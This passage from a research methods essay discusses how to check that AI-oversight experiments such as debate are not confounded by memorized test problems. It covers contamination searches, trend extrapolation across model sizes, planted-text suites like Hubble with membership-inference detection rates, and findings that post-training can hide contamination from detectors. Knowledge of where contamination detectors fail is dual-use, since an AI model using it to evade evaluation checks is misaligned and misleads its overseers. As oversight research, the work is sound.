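A researcher can also keep the frontier model and add a searchable one as a check. Suppose debate between copies of Olmo 3.1 raises the judge's accuracy by 10 points on problems with no match in Olmo's training data, and debate between copies of a frontier model raises it by 12 points. Memorized answers can't easily explain the first gain, which makes them a less likely explanation for the second.

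If debate helps only with the frontier model, the reason could be its greater ability or its memory. To investigate, the researcher can divide the problems into those with a close match in Olmo's training data and those without, on the assumption that the frontier model's developer collected many of the same web pages. A gain of 12 points in both groups would suggest that memory plays little part. A gain of 20 points for problems with a match and 4 for the rest would be a reason to suspect memory. Easier problems are more likely to have matches, as Spiesberger and colleagues found for CodeForces, so the two groups need to be equally difficult. A small set of new problems would provide a further check.

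The hard part is finding problems that suit both models. If Olmo 3.1 gets a third of the problems wrong, the frontier model may get nearly all of them right. Dhoot and colleagues chose separate questions for each model to account for differences in ability, but then the models don't face the same test. It is probably better to use problems with a wide range of difficulty and report results by how often each model solves a problem, though this takes many more problems.

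### Fitting a trend across model sizes

Researchers could measure an oversight result on each of Olmicro's five sizes and extrapolate the trend to larger models. The average benchmark score rises from 27.4 for the smallest model to 56.5 for the largest. A line that Ai2 fitted to the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points.

Oversight results may not be this regular. In the checkpoint study by Yao and colleagues, the student first failed, then improved, then stopped improving. Extending the middle stage in a straight line would have wrongly predicted further gains.

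Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much a model's explanation of one decision helps other models predict its next decision on a similar case. Explanations corrected between 11% and 37% of the wrong predictions, depending on the model. The figure rose steadily across six sizes of Qwen 3 but showed no clear trend among the closed models. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the link with size does not hold above a modest level of ability. Extrapolating from the small Qwen models would have greatly overestimated the figure for GPT-5.2.

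The gap in size is also very large. The largest Olmicro model is ten times the size of the smallest, and K2-Horizon's largest model has about 139 times as many parameters as the largest Olmicro. Ai2 also trained the larger Olmicro models on more text, so the trend combines the effects of size and data. The trend is worth fitting if the researcher first uses it to predict the result for a much larger open model, such as Olmo 3 32B, and then runs that experiment. If the prediction fails, the researcher shouldn't trust the trend for a frontier model.

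### Planting problems in known doses

Fully open models can also show how well contamination tests work, which would help researchers interpret those tests on closed models. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) introduces a family of models built for this purpose, with 1 or 8 billion parameters and 100 or 500 billion tokens of training text. Each main model has a standard version and a version with extra texts inserted at random places in the training data. The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed documents that already matched an inserted text, so they knew the true number of copies.

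They then ran four membership inference attacks on the largest model. The table gives the best attack's score for each kind of text, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Copies in training | MMLU questions | Biographies | Book passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose a researcher sets the best MMLU attack to flag 5% of the questions the model never saw. If the scores for seen and unseen questions follow bell curves of equal width, the attack would catch about 9% of the questions that appeared once in the training data and 72% of those that appeared 16 times. A negative result would therefore be fairly good evidence that a question wasn't repeated many times, but almost no evidence that it didn't appear once.

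These error rates are only a rough guide to a closed frontier model. Wei and colleagues found that larger models memorize a text from fewer copies, while a larger training set weakens the effect of each copy. A frontier model is larger and has more training data, so the net effect is hard to predict. The attacks also require the probability the model assigns to each token of a text, which closed services often don't provide.

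Post-training can make contamination harder to detect, and the Hubble models have had no post-training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning after contamination helps hide the evidence. One detector's average score fell from 57 after 64 steps of this training to 53 after 156, on a scale where 50 is guessing. The drop is small, but the score was already close to guessing at 64 steps.

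Hubble doesn't include planted GSM8K or MATH problems either. Schaeffer and colleagues planted MATH problems during pretraining, but only in very small models. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) contaminated Pythia 12B with GSM8K's test questions, and separately with reworded versions. It used fine-tuning, which comes after pretraining and may leave stronger traces.

A suite would be more useful for oversight if researchers planted math problems in the training data and then ran the oversight experiment on the resulting models. A researcher could continue training a late Olmo 3 checkpoint on text that includes a randomly chosen half of the test problems, and then use the model in a debate. The difference in the judge's accuracy between planted and unplanted problems would show how much exposure matters. The researcher would need to consider when to plant the problems, since Wei and colleagues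 found that their 1-billion-parameter models forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training and best remembered those from the last quarter.

### Letting an outsider search a closed developer's data

The most direct solution would be for a closed developer to let an outside assessor search its training data for a researcher's test problems. The assessor would report only which problems had a match, so the developer wouldn't have to publish anything else. Nobody seems to have published the results of such a search.

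For the results to be convincing, the assessor would also have to show how well the search works. The assessor could draw 50 math problems at random from the training data, reword them and search for the new versions. If the search finds 45, it misses roughly one reworded problem in ten. The assessor can also search for 50 newly written problems. If none produces a match, the false alarm rate is probably below 6%. The search would have to cover every training stage, and the researcher should send the problems to the assessor rather than to the developer.

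Developers have reasons to refuse. Their choice of data is a trade secret, and a list of matches could become evidence in a copyright lawsuit. Wei and colleagues noted in 2025 that US courts had yet to settle whether training on copyrighted text is fair use. Even if a developer agreed, readers would have to trust the assessor, since they couldn't repeat the search with a better method.
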